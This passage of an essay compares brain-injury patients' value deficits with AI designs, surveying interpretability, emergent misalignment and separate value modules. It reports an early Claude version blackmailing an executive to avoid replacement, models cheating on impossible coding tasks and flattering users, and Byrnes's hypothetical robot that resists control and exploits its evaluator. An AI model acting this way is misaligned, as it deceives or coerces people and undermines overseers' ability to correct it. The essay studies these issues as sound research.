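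The damage also looked selective, harming maths and science more than factual recall. Turning off the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on school maths and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. But the researchers ran this comparison only in layer 2, where the damage harmed maths least. Damage in layer 5 left the model unable to solve almost any maths problem, and it might harm recall too.

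The length of the answers could also explain part of the difference. Suppose the damage gives every token a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer. A ten-token fact would then be derailed only 1% of the time, but a 700-token solution would be derailed about half the time. Layer-2 damage did cut accuracy on the main maths test by about half. A small general fault could therefore look like a selective loss of reasoning. A fair test would need long answers that require little reasoning.

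Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and name two other confounds. A probe trained on a different batch of answers might pick different neurons. The chosen neurons might also overlap with the few positions in the hidden state where activity is unusually large, and those positions could matter for many purposes. They partly checked this by switching off four other types of important components in layer 2. Switching off the most harmful of these lowered the score on the main maths test by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent replication, but do not give its results.

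As with a brain injury, the loss shows that the model depended on something in the damaged part, but that may not have been the value estimate. A related experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that value information can at least be useful. They found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in value from one paragraph to the next. At each paragraph, they had a model write four continuations and used these neurons' activity to choose which one to keep. Three models averaged 72.3% on the maths problems this way, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. But a program outside the model used the signal to choose, and nobody has shown that the model does the same when it works alone.

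### Whether a single neuron is a meaningful unit

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn by studying neurons one at a time, but that dispute is about a different kind of neuron. Each layer contains a block of hidden units, and most researchers use the word "neuron" only for these. An active unit adds a fixed pattern to the whole hidden state.

The usual view is that a single neuron contributes to several unrelated features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still started from this view. Two months later, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases and estimated that, in one open model, roughly 90% of cases have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He calls this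 a working hypothesis and says the number depends on how weak activity is counted.

Other work partly supports him. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as compact a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to split activity into simpler features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic-backed study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the hidden state instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

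A function can still depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and in Google's Gemma 3 family the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

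Even if Cammarata is right, his argument is not evidence for value neurons. A hidden unit writes to many positions in the hidden state, and each position receives contributions from many units. Setting one position to zero therefore removes part of what many units wrote, and some of that may have nothing to do with value. It would be more convincing to find the hidden units that write the value estimate and switch off only those.

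### The reverse of the clinical pattern

If the result holds, it is close to the opposite of EVR's case. The damaged model could still recall facts but could no longer reason through most maths problems. A person with the same deficit would fail the intelligence tests that EVR passed.

The difference probably comes from what is being valued. Someone who could not tell whether a proof was going well would not know when to abandon an approach, and would do badly at maths however much they cared about other people. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that reasoning relies on a sense of progress, and that removing every kind of evaluation from a reasoning system would harm it. It is not evidence about whether a system's moral commitments could be kept separate from its reasoning.

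### When narrow training changes conduct in general

A language model's moral conduct can change suddenly and broadly. In *emergent misalignment*, further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers discovered this in 2025 in models trained on computer code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from their experiment. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the model must have been learning something from the code's apparent purpose.

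In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Honesty on a separate test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then tried to repair the model by *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the hidden state while the model writes. They used a pattern for honesty taken from the undamaged model. One method raised honesty to 79.4% but left 24.2% of answers misaligned, and another raised it to 74.6% but left 20.8% misaligned. Both honesty scores were well above the original level. Because restoring honesty did not fully restore the rest of good conduct, the two seem to be partly distinct inside the model.

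The most detailed explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model already contains patterns for different kinds of character, or *personas*, and that bad training data strengthens a bad one. To test this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used two simple operations. If $h$ is the hidden state and $u$ is a pattern of length 1, then

$$h_{\text{removed}}=h-(u\cdot h)\,u,\qquad h_{\text{added}}=h+\alpha u$$

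The product $u\cdot h$ measures how much of the pattern is present, and the first operation removes that amount. For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $u=(1,0)$, removal leaves $(0,4)$. The second operation adds the pattern in an amount set by $\alpha$.

The experiment used a small group of such patterns common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Without intervention, training produced broad misalignment in 27.7% of answers. When the researchers removed the patterns from the hidden state throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. When they added the patterns to a model that had received no bad training, the rate rose with the amount added and reached 45.4%.

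These results count against the simpler explanation that the weight changes serving the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. If that were the full explanation, blocking the same patterns in the weight changes should have helped, but it made no difference.

Other studies suggest the tendency exists before the bad training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activity before the training to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, by their importance to the misalignment. Three of the top five locations were the same in every model the researchers trained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report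 that further training reuses the functions that neurons already had after pre-training.

The question is still open, though. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), researchers have tested the competing explanations on setups too different to compare. Misalignment rates also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

Emergent misalignment slightly resembles the patients' condition, because one change affects conduct in many areas. But the patients lost something, whereas the model seems to have gained a bad influence, and removing it prevents the harm. It is also unclear how much of the model's intelligence survives. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the usual measure cannot distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, and proposes reporting both. Further training can also weaken a model's trained-in refusals while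 leaving most of its abilities intact.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

According to the somatic marker hypothesis, emotion links knowledge to choice. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for something that plays this part in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

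The emotion patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, and the researchers varied only the dose. The patterns' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the patterns affect choices. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, those changes would turn an even choice into a 77% or a 15% chance of being picked. The added patterns were strong, at half the typical size of the model's total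 internal activity.

Much smaller pushes changed moral conduct. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant at a company and learns from emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" pattern at 5% of typical activity raised the rate to 72%, while adding the "calm" pattern reduced it to zero. Subtracting "desperate" also reduced it to zero, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. The researchers had to use an early version because the finished model showed too many signs of recognising the test and never blackmailed anyone.

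The result was similar on coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" pattern and in about 70% when they added it. Adding the "loving" pattern made the model more likely to flatter users who held false beliefs, and subtracting it made the model harsher.

Like somatic markers, these patterns can bias a choice without leaving a trace in the reasoning. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the desperation pattern, the model cheated more, but its written reasoning in the one example they describe showed no sign of emotion. The model has no body, so the closest match in Damasio's theory is the as-if loop. The researchers also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a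 character in a story. The researchers stress that none of this shows the model feels anything.

The results complicate the argument in *Alignment as Neural Integration* that current AI lacks emotional signals which shape its plans from the start. Claude has signals that affect its choices as it makes them, and it probably learned most of these signals from human writing. But they push it towards blackmail as readily as away from it, so building such signals into a system's reasoning would not be enough to make it behave well.

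Emotion and planning also interact. Adding a little anger made blackmail more common, but adding a lot led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Steering differs from a lesion because it adds or subtracts a fixed amount of a pattern, and that amount may never occur naturally. But the researchers also found more desperation and less calm in prompts that led to more blackmail without steering, which suggests that the patterns matter in ordinary use too.

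### Knowing what to do and doing it

Language models can also fail to act on their own correct reasoning. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a game in which a model repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with its own average reward. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A well-known rule does this by giving each button a score, one common form of which is

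$$\text{score}=\bar r+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the button's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. Suppose that after 12 presses, red has averaged 0.5 over ten presses and blue 0.3 over two. Red scores 1.2 and blue 1.9, so the rule picks blue, because the player has learned little about it from two presses. A button the player has never pressed has an infinite score, so the rule picks it first.

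The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. In 64 games of 50 presses each, it identified the right button 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases and made what the researchers call a greedy choice in 58% (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

A choice counts as greedy if it is the best among the buttons already tried but not the best overall. The model's usual mistake was therefore to press a familiar button just after calculating that it should try a new one. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it chose well among them, and its results came close to those of the rule.

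This looks like the behaviour of the three patients in the 1997 card experiment, who could explain which decks were good but kept choosing the bad ones. The errors are also somewhat similar, since the patients too stuck with options that had done well early. But training helped the models, whereas EVR did not improve when he repeated the card game, so the models' problem looks more like a habit that training can correct than a missing component. After reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma explored more buttons, and its average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game.

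Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues say researchers should repeat the work on frontier models. The gap may be much smaller in current models.

In the blackmail experiment, which used a stronger model, the unsteered model typically expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it chose it. EVR's moral answers were also better than his conduct. But the model's bad choice seems to result partly from a strong push toward blackmail, because adding calm or subtracting desperation stopped it. The patients who did less work for a stranger seemed to lack motivation, and nothing suggests that they were under similar pressure.

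Subtracting the "nervous" pattern resembles the patients' flat emotions more closely. The model blackmailed more often, expressed few moral reservations and offered confident justifications. Its stated judgement got worse along with its conduct, as it did when patients with vmPFC damage judged attempted murder too leniently.

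## Value modules that act while the system runs

The value signals in these experiments were part of the language model, so researchers had to find them before they could change them. A developer can instead add a separate evaluator and keep it running after training. People who favour this arrangement expect the evaluator's standards to stay the same from task to task and to be easier to inspect and revise than values spread through billions of parameters.

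### Scoring drafts

The simplest run-time evaluator is a reward model that the developer keeps after training and uses to pick the best of several drafts. If the language model writes an acceptable answer only one time in five, the chance that 16 drafts include at least one is $1-0.8^{16}$, or 97%, but the reward model still has to score an acceptable draft highest.

Selecting among drafts can produce much the same behaviour as training. The reference model writes many drafts, and the developer picks one at random, with each draft's chance proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. This approximates the best policy. In the example about heating a flat, with $\beta=1$, the user would again receive answer B about 64% of the time. But with selection the reward model stays separate, so the developer can replace it without retraining the language model.

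Writing many drafts takes a lot of compute and gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one draft in a thousand gets a top score it doesn't deserve. The chance that a batch includes at least one such draft is 1.6% for 16 drafts and 63% for 1,000.

Other methods guide the language model while it writes. An ordinary reward model judges whole answers, so these methods need something closer to a value function. One of them, RE-Control, trains a small network to predict harm from the hidden state. In the version Chen and colleagues tested, a program lowers the predicted harm before each new token by adjusting the hidden state in 30 small steps.

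### A value space beside a frozen language model

Chen and colleagues call their design the Stable Value Guidance Transformer. Its small module reads the frozen language model's hidden state at a middle or later layer (layer 20 of 28 in one Llama model) and compresses it into a list of 128 or 256 numbers. The *value space* is the set of possible lists. One part of the module evaluates the answer so far separately from the user's prompt. Another part relates the answer to the prompt, because a reply that is harmless for one question can be dangerous for another.

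A scorer then turns the list into a risk score $s$. If the score is above zero, the module calculates a correction:

$$\Delta z=-\eta\,s\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The strength $\eta$ is normally 1. If $g=(3,4)$ and $s=5$, the correction is $(-0.6,-0.8)$, which would lower the score by $3\times0.6+4\times0.8=5$, to exactly zero, the border between harmful and safe text.

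The published scorer is a single linear layer, so its gradient is the same for every text. The correction therefore always points in the same direction, and only its size changes.

Another network, the bridge, turns the correction into five to ten *bridge tokens*. These have the same format as the language model's hidden state and sit between the prompt and the answer, where the later layers can use them just as they use the words of the prompt. The bridge builds them partly from the hidden state so that they resemble activity the language model could have produced.

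The module can refresh the bridge tokens at every step, but by default it does so every five tokens, blending 80% of the old version with 20% of a new one. After 20 tokens, the original version still makes up $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the blend. This smoothing keeps one odd word from changing the guidance abruptly.

Training has three stages. The module first learns to recognise harmful text without any context. It then learns from prompts paired with answers, which matters most for harm that depends on the question. For the Llama model on BeaverTails, a collection of such pairs, this second stage raised the chance of rating a harmful answer as riskier than a harmless one from 78% to 91%. The third stage trains only the bridge, using safe answers, to make those answers more likely while keeping the risk score low throughout.

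Chen and colleagues tested the design on four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The first two measures in the table are average harmful scores from 0 to 100. The third is the share of adversarial prompts that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, with five prompts for each of 200 harmful requests.

| Language model | WildGuard, without → with module | BeaverTails, without → with module | HarmBench, without → with module |
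|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 24.4 → 2.7 | 35.9 → 19.9 | 68.7% → 14.0% |
| Qwen2 (1.5 billion) | 26.8 → 6.2 | 59.9 → 28.0 | 70.3% → 19.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 29.7 → 7.8 | 59.0 → 28.6 | 67.0% → 18.5% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 23.8 → 6.6 | 50.9 → 13.4 | 77.2% → 17.2% |

The module cut harmful scores by over 70% for all four models on WildGuard and HarmBench. On BeaverTails, it did so only for Mistral, while the other three models' scores fell by 45% to 53%.

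The HarmBench results are the most convincing because an independent classifier judged them. On the other two tests, the harmfulness scores come from the module's own scorer, which the bridge was trained to satisfy. On a sample of 100 HarmBench prompts, results from three more judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closely matched the classifier's. Across all four judges, the attack success rate was 63% to 67% without the module and 19% to 21% with it.

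The module also did better than the alternatives on the Llama model. Training with DPO on the same kind of data lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks to 25.5%, and RE-Control lowered it to 30.5%. Both made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while the module made it only slightly worse.

Much of the module's benefit seems to come from a general push towards refusing, rather than from evaluating each answer. Chen and colleagues compared the module with *prefix tuning*, in which developers train a fixed set of extra tokens that don't change in response to what the model is writing. With ten of these tokens and the same safety training, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 67.0% to 31.5%, which is about three quarters of the improvement the module achieved. The module's additional gain is still substantial.

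They also tested which parts of the design mattered. Adding the correction directly to the Llama model's hidden state, instead of using bridge tokens, gave a WildGuard score of 13.3 rather than 7.8 and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Bridge tokens worked less well when the module never refreshed them, and also when they weren't smoothed. On GPT-2, the module recognised harm best when it read a layer 50–80% of the way through the network.

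The main drawback is that the Llama model took 52% to 65% longer to write an answer, though it needed only about 3% more memory. Its score fell from 55% to 53% on a general knowledge test and from 64% to 61% on school maths, differences small enough to be due to chance. It also wrongly refused 41 of 250 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, up from 37.

All four language models are small and old. A current model may already have much better safety training, which would leave the module less to correct, but it may also face cleverer attacks.

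### A moral module for a therapy assistant

The value space represents only one broad idea of safety. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a module that applies explicit moral rules. They argue that current AI agents use a single policy to decide both what would work and what is permissible. When such an agent acts badly, people cannot tell which of these it got wrong, and anyone it harms has no particular rule or judgement to contest. Testers also have to check the whole policy, because it has no separate moral part.

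Their moral module decides which kinds of action are permissible, and another component chooses a specific action. They think this division is natural because moral reasons usually concern kinds of action. There is a moral reason to respect a patient's privacy, for example, but not to produce one particular string of tokens.

The module stores rules that connect facts to kinds of action, along with priorities for when the rules conflict. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow a patient's explicit wishes. The second rule has priority.

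A patient then writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. His location is private and he has not asked for anything, so only the privacy rule applies. Calling for help would reveal his location, so the assistant does nothing.

A human adviser reviews the case and says the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds a third rule, to report such risks, and ranks it above the privacy rule, which was the only rule that had applied. If the same thing happens again, the assistant can call for help.

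In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The reporting rule outranks the privacy rule, but nobody has ranked the reporting rule against the rule about following the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the request. The other component must then choose, perhaps by estimating how serious the danger is or which action would be better therapy.

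So in the hardest case, the component that was supposed to handle only the means has to make the moral decision. The adviser could rank the two rules afterwards, but either ranking would sometimes be wrong, because a vague remark and an immediate danger call for different responses. More detailed rules could distinguish them, but someone would have to think of each distinction.

This example shows how the design would work but does not test it. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but leave evaluation to future work. They plan to test how much the moral rules reduce performance, how reliably agents follow them in new situations, and whether real overseers can give useful advice.

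### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more ambitious separation in 2022. In his design, a world model predicts the results of the machine's possible actions. A cost module gives each predicted situation a single number for the discomfort it would cause the machine, and a planner looks for actions that keep the total low.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the cost module into two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine, and never learns. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so it is a value function for discomfort instead of reward.

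Suppose a robot can reach its charger through a hot boiler room or along a corridor. The heat in the boiler room has an intrinsic cost of 6, and the critic predicts a further cost of 3 from later damage. The corridor has an intrinsic cost of 2 for the energy used, and the critic predicts no further cost. The planner compares the totals, 9 and 2, and chooses the corridor.

LeCun suggested that the intrinsic cost could include pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying people's company and disliking their pain. He compared this part to the amygdala and expected such machines to have the equivalent of emotions. He wanted the intrinsic cost to be impossible to change, to keep a machine from drifting into bad behaviour. But he also let another component adjust how strongly it influenced behaviour in different tasks.

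LeCun has since left Meta to develop world models at his startup AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Researchers have built parts of the design, mostly for simple planning tasks. The standard planner minimises the distance between a predicted state and a goal state, according to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026). The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a trained critic to estimate how far the imagined end of each plan is from the goal.

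These planners use a goal that somebody supplies for each task, instead of LeCun's permanent drives. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) describes the planning cost in current systems of this kind as distance from the goal plus uncertainty, with no term that rewards exploring new states, so they lack a form of curiosity. They also lack the social drives that were supposed to make the machine behave kindly.

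### Byrnes's steering system

Byrnes's division of the brain resembles LeCun's design, with the steering subsystem's innate drives playing the role of the intrinsic cost. The steering subsystem makes sweet food pleasant to a child without any learning, while the learning subsystem learns which cupboard contains the biscuits and comes to expect the pleasure. On this comparison, the vmPFC would be closer to the critic than to the intrinsic cost.

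But Byrnes does not think the division makes a machine safe. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would give a capable machine reasons to resist control. For example, a robot that wants to avoid an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it away from the charger.

Social drives might restrain such a robot, but LeCun described them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes imagines how an engineer might build them. People watch videos from the robot's cameras and rate how much joy, praise and pain they see. The engineer trains a network to predict these ratings, freezes it, and puts it in the cost module. The robot could then get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them enough heroin that they keep thanking it.

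Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun might have had something better in mind. But the example shows that keeping a drive fixed helps only if the engineer has specified the right one, and nobody knows how to write a drive that reliably produces kindness.

### Whether a fixed evaluator stays reliable

A module with unchanging standards can still apply them badly if its assessment of the situation is wrong. The rules in the therapy example are easy to state, but applying them requires inferring from a message that the patient is in danger. That is easy when he announces his plan, and much harder when he cancels his appointments and gives away his dog. To detect the danger in the second case, a module would need much of the knowledge about people that the assistant has.

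The Stable Value Guidance Transformer gets this knowledge from the language model's hidden state, so it is only partly independent. If the hidden state contains no sign that a request is dangerous, the module has little information for recognizing the danger. Chen and colleagues report that the scorer fails in about 10% of cases, particularly when role-play or several steps of reasoning disguise the harmful intent.

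Their best evidence for stability comes from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations they did not use in training. They measured how often a scorer rated a harmful text as riskier than a harmless one. A simple scorer that read the hidden state directly fell from 88% on familiar data to 55% on ToxicChat, where guessing would give 50%. Adding an ordinary network about the size of the module's encoder raised the ToxicChat figure only to 57.5%. With the value space, the scorer fell from 96% to 79%. The complete system also cut successful attacks on 100 ToxicChat prompts from 67% to 23%.

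The value space clearly transfers better than the simpler scorers, though it loses much of its accuracy. These tests cover only harmful versus harmless text, so they do not show that the module could apply values such as fairness or honesty consistently.

A module that depends on another network's hidden state also has to match that network. Chen and colleagues trained a separate module for each language model. If a developer later updates the language model, the numbers in its hidden state may represent different things, and the old module could produce wrong results.

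This problem is harder in LeCun's design, because the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. An engineer could connect the intrinsic cost directly to a battery gauge, whose readings keep their meaning. But no gauge measures whether a person is happy, so social drives would have to rely on the world model's descriptions, which can change as it learns.

### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

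A planner that compares many actions will tend to find ones the evaluator wrongly rates as good. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that enjoys videos of happy people because they raise its social score. While editing its own videos, it finds that a strange visual texture raises the score even more. The critic can make similar mistakes about plans unlike anything in its experience. In either case, the robot can exploit the error without intending to cheat, because its evaluator rates the plan as unusually good.

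Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, show that this can happen even when the goal is correct. They had a simulated robot find its way through a maze, using a frozen world model to predict where its movements would lead. The cost was the distance from the goal. If $C_{\text{true}}$ is a plan's real cost and $\epsilon$ is how much the world model underestimates it, the planner minimises

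$$C_{\text{predicted}}=C_{\text{true}}-\epsilon$$

It can do this by finding a better plan, which lowers $C_{\text{true}}$, or by finding one whose results the world model predicts too favorably, which raises $\epsilon$.

Across 720 starting situations, the first 10 steps of search reduced the average real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the real error had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. When the researchers instead generated 100 plans by imitating recorded movements and used the world model to choose among them, the error was 20.2.

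The choice among independent plans worked because the world model could still compare them. In another test, it picked the best of eight independent plans 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the eight plans came from long searches, it picked the best one only 12% of the time. An error that affects every plan equally does not change their ranking, but a long search favours the plans with the largest errors.

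This is a partial reply to Byrnes. A fixed evaluator can be useful for choosing among options if the component that produced them wasn't trying to raise the score and the search is short. But the experiment involved movement in a maze. An AI that invents technology would have to consider plans unlike any in its records, and an evaluator's mistakes are hardest to predict for those plans.

A reasoner that learns could also adapt to the evaluator. The Stable Value Guidance Transformer largely avoids this because the language model stays frozen. But the bridge learns to lower the risk score, so it could learn to get low scores for harmful answers. The outside judges' verdicts suggest it mostly learned to prevent harmful answers instead.

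One of the published examples is less reassuring, because it shows that an answer can get a low risk score and count as a refusal without refusing anything. A user asked which historical artefact would be easy to destroy, and GPT-2 with the module began its answer with "I cannot recommend it enough." The scorer rated the answer's risk as close to zero. The answer also counted as a refusal, probably because the test matches phrases such as "I cannot". The rest of the answer was about preserving artefacts, so it was harmless.

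Training the language model further with the module attached would increase the danger, because rewarding completed tasks might favour hidden states in which the module fails to detect harm. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the module out of that training and checking the results with another evaluator that the system never encounters.

### What people can inspect

Jahn and colleagues' moral module is the easiest to inspect. After the assistant fails to help the first patient, an overseer can see which rule applied and that no rule about danger existed. The inspection is less complete if a neural network identifies the facts in the message, because the overseer can see which facts it identified but not necessarily how.

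The Stable Value Guidance Transformer reveals less. Engineers can watch its risk score rise and fall as the language model writes, which they can't do with an ordinary chatbot. But the correction always points in the same direction, so it shows how risky the text seems but not what the problem is. A threat and a leaked address could produce the same correction. LeCun's single cost is similarly limited unless engineers also record the separate drives behind it.

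Such a narrow channel can also lead to worse decisions. If the therapy assistant receives only an instruction to protect the patient's location, nothing prompts it to look for a compromise, such as asking his permission to share it. Jahn and colleagues therefore let their moral module send its reasons along with its verdict. Chen and colleagues instead use bridge tokens, which combine the correction with information from the hidden state.

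These richer channels weaken the separation between values and reasoning. If the reasoner can interpret moral reasons and use them in a plan, it has to understand morality too, and it can misinterpret those reasons. Developers can still keep a readable record of the verdict and the reasons, even if the reasoner's use of them is harder to follow.

### Corrections and faults that reach every decision

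Revising the Stable Value Guidance Transformer takes more work than revising the system in the therapy example, where one adviser's comment adds one rule. Each training stage used tens of thousands of examples, and a new standard would need new labels. But Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on a server with five consumer graphics cards, so a developer could revise a module like theirs far more cheaply than a large language model. The researchers also suggest swapping modules to suit different cultures, though they have not tested how several modules with conflicting values would work together.

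A change or a mistake in a central module affects every decision that passes through it. The privacy rule would have stopped the assistant from helping in any similar emergency until someone noticed. A scorer that had learned to treat a dialect as threatening could interfere with every conversation in that dialect.

Emergent misalignment shows that mistakes can also spread when values are distributed through the whole network. If the fault is in a separate module, engineers at least know where to look, and one repair can correct all the decisions the fault affected. They could also run several evaluators trained on different data and send disagreements to a person. That would catch some errors made by a single evaluator, but evaluators that read the same hidden state could still miss the same danger.

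## The argument from patients to AI, premise by premise

*Alignment as Neural Integration*, the LessWrong essay that warns against "bolted-on" values, compares current AI to people with vmPFC damage, who can reason well but decide poorly. It expects AI that gets its values late in training to fail in a similar way. The essay does not discuss value modules, but engineers attach a module like that of Chen and colleagues after the language model is finished, which is later still. Its reasoning should therefore count against modules too:

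1. The patients can still reason.
2. They have lost a value signal.
3. That loss explains their bad choices.
4. An AI with a separate value module is in the same position as the patients.
5. Such an AI will therefore choose badly.

### What the patients lost

EVR's test scores support the first premise. But other patients thought of fewer ways to solve everyday problems, and some judged attempted murder too leniently. The argument can still work if patients have some weakness in reasoning, as long as that weakness doesn't explain their bad choices by itself. EVR meets that condition better than most of the other patients.

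"Lost" is too strong for the second premise. The patients Yu and colleagues tested had unsteady preferences, but those preferences still followed an ordinary ranking. *Economic and social values in the brain* describes such inconsistencies as small and notes that patients still decide readily. In the devaluation experiment, patients knew they had tired of a food but kept working for it. All these patients had some kind of value signal, but it was noisy or failed to guide their choices.

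The premise also doesn't cover values in the plural, such as fairness. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values lie mainly in concepts that people learn through language and culture, while the brain's reward circuits help make those concepts feel good or bad. If so, an injury could weaken the feeling attached to fairness but spare the concept and its links to other ideas. That would fit the adults who can still explain moral rules.

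The third premise began as an inference from two symptoms that appeared together, lost feeling and bad choices. Damasio wrote in *Descartes' Error*, in a passage quoted in First Things' *More Than Cool Reason*, that this correlation suggested to him that feeling was an integral part of the machinery of reason. But one injury can cause both symptoms without either causing the other. The patients' success with reshuffled decks suggests that lost feeling is not the main reason they choose badly, at least in the card game.

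### A missing signal and a separate one

The fourth premise has a more serious problem. The patients show what happens when a signal is missing, weak or cut off, but an AI with a working value module still receives the signal from another component.

The patients are evidence about separation only if the brain keeps valuation partly separate from reasoning. Even then, an AI with a working values module is better compared to a healthy person, whose valuation and reasoning are separate but connected. The healthy volunteers in these experiments mostly chose well.

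The essay's own example of good integration supports this objection. It describes the anterior cingulate cortex as comparing motivational signals with plans and flagging conflicts between them, which makes it a dedicated part with good connections to the systems it serves. The essay also treats AI as a new layer of thinking added to human beings, whose feelings and needs should keep their authority over it. In that picture, the values are in people and much of the reasoning is in a machine, so the two are separate however engineers build the machine. The essay criticizes a chat window for passing messages along without checking them against the person's values, which is an argument for a better connection.

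The best reply is that connection is a matter of degree. The patients at the food buttons judged correctly, but their judgement did not control their choice. A module's score could likewise be correct but arrive too late, have too little influence, or leave out the reason that would have changed the plan. Parts that developed together may exchange far more information than a designer can send through five to ten bridge tokens. An AI with a separate module might therefore always have a mild form of the patients' problem, in which correct judgements fail to control choices.

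This reply preserves part of the argument but changes its conclusion. The danger is now a poor connection between values and reasoning, which developers can test for. Some attacks in Chen and colleagues' main test succeeded despite the module. For each one, a developer could check whether the scorer failed to detect the harm or whether the language model wrote the answer even though the scorer detected the harm. Only the second failure would resemble the patient at the button.

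Combining values and reasoning in one network does not prevent a model from departing from its stated values either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with their responses. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had an alignment rate of 45% when it answered directly and 42% when it reasoned first. The difference is small, but reasoning first did not close the gap between its stated values and its responses.

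### A case against separation without the patients

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) reaches the essay's conclusion by a different argument. It argues that an intelligent system uses values to determine what is relevant. A system that first built a neutral picture of the world and only then evaluated every possible action would never finish, a difficulty known as the *frame problem*.

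Chess gives a sense of the numbers. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

$$30^{60}\approx 4\times10^{88}$$

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. Heylighen concludes that intelligence and values cannot be independent of each other, and points out that organisms have no separate value module. They have many small mechanisms that each rule out bad options early, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can act.

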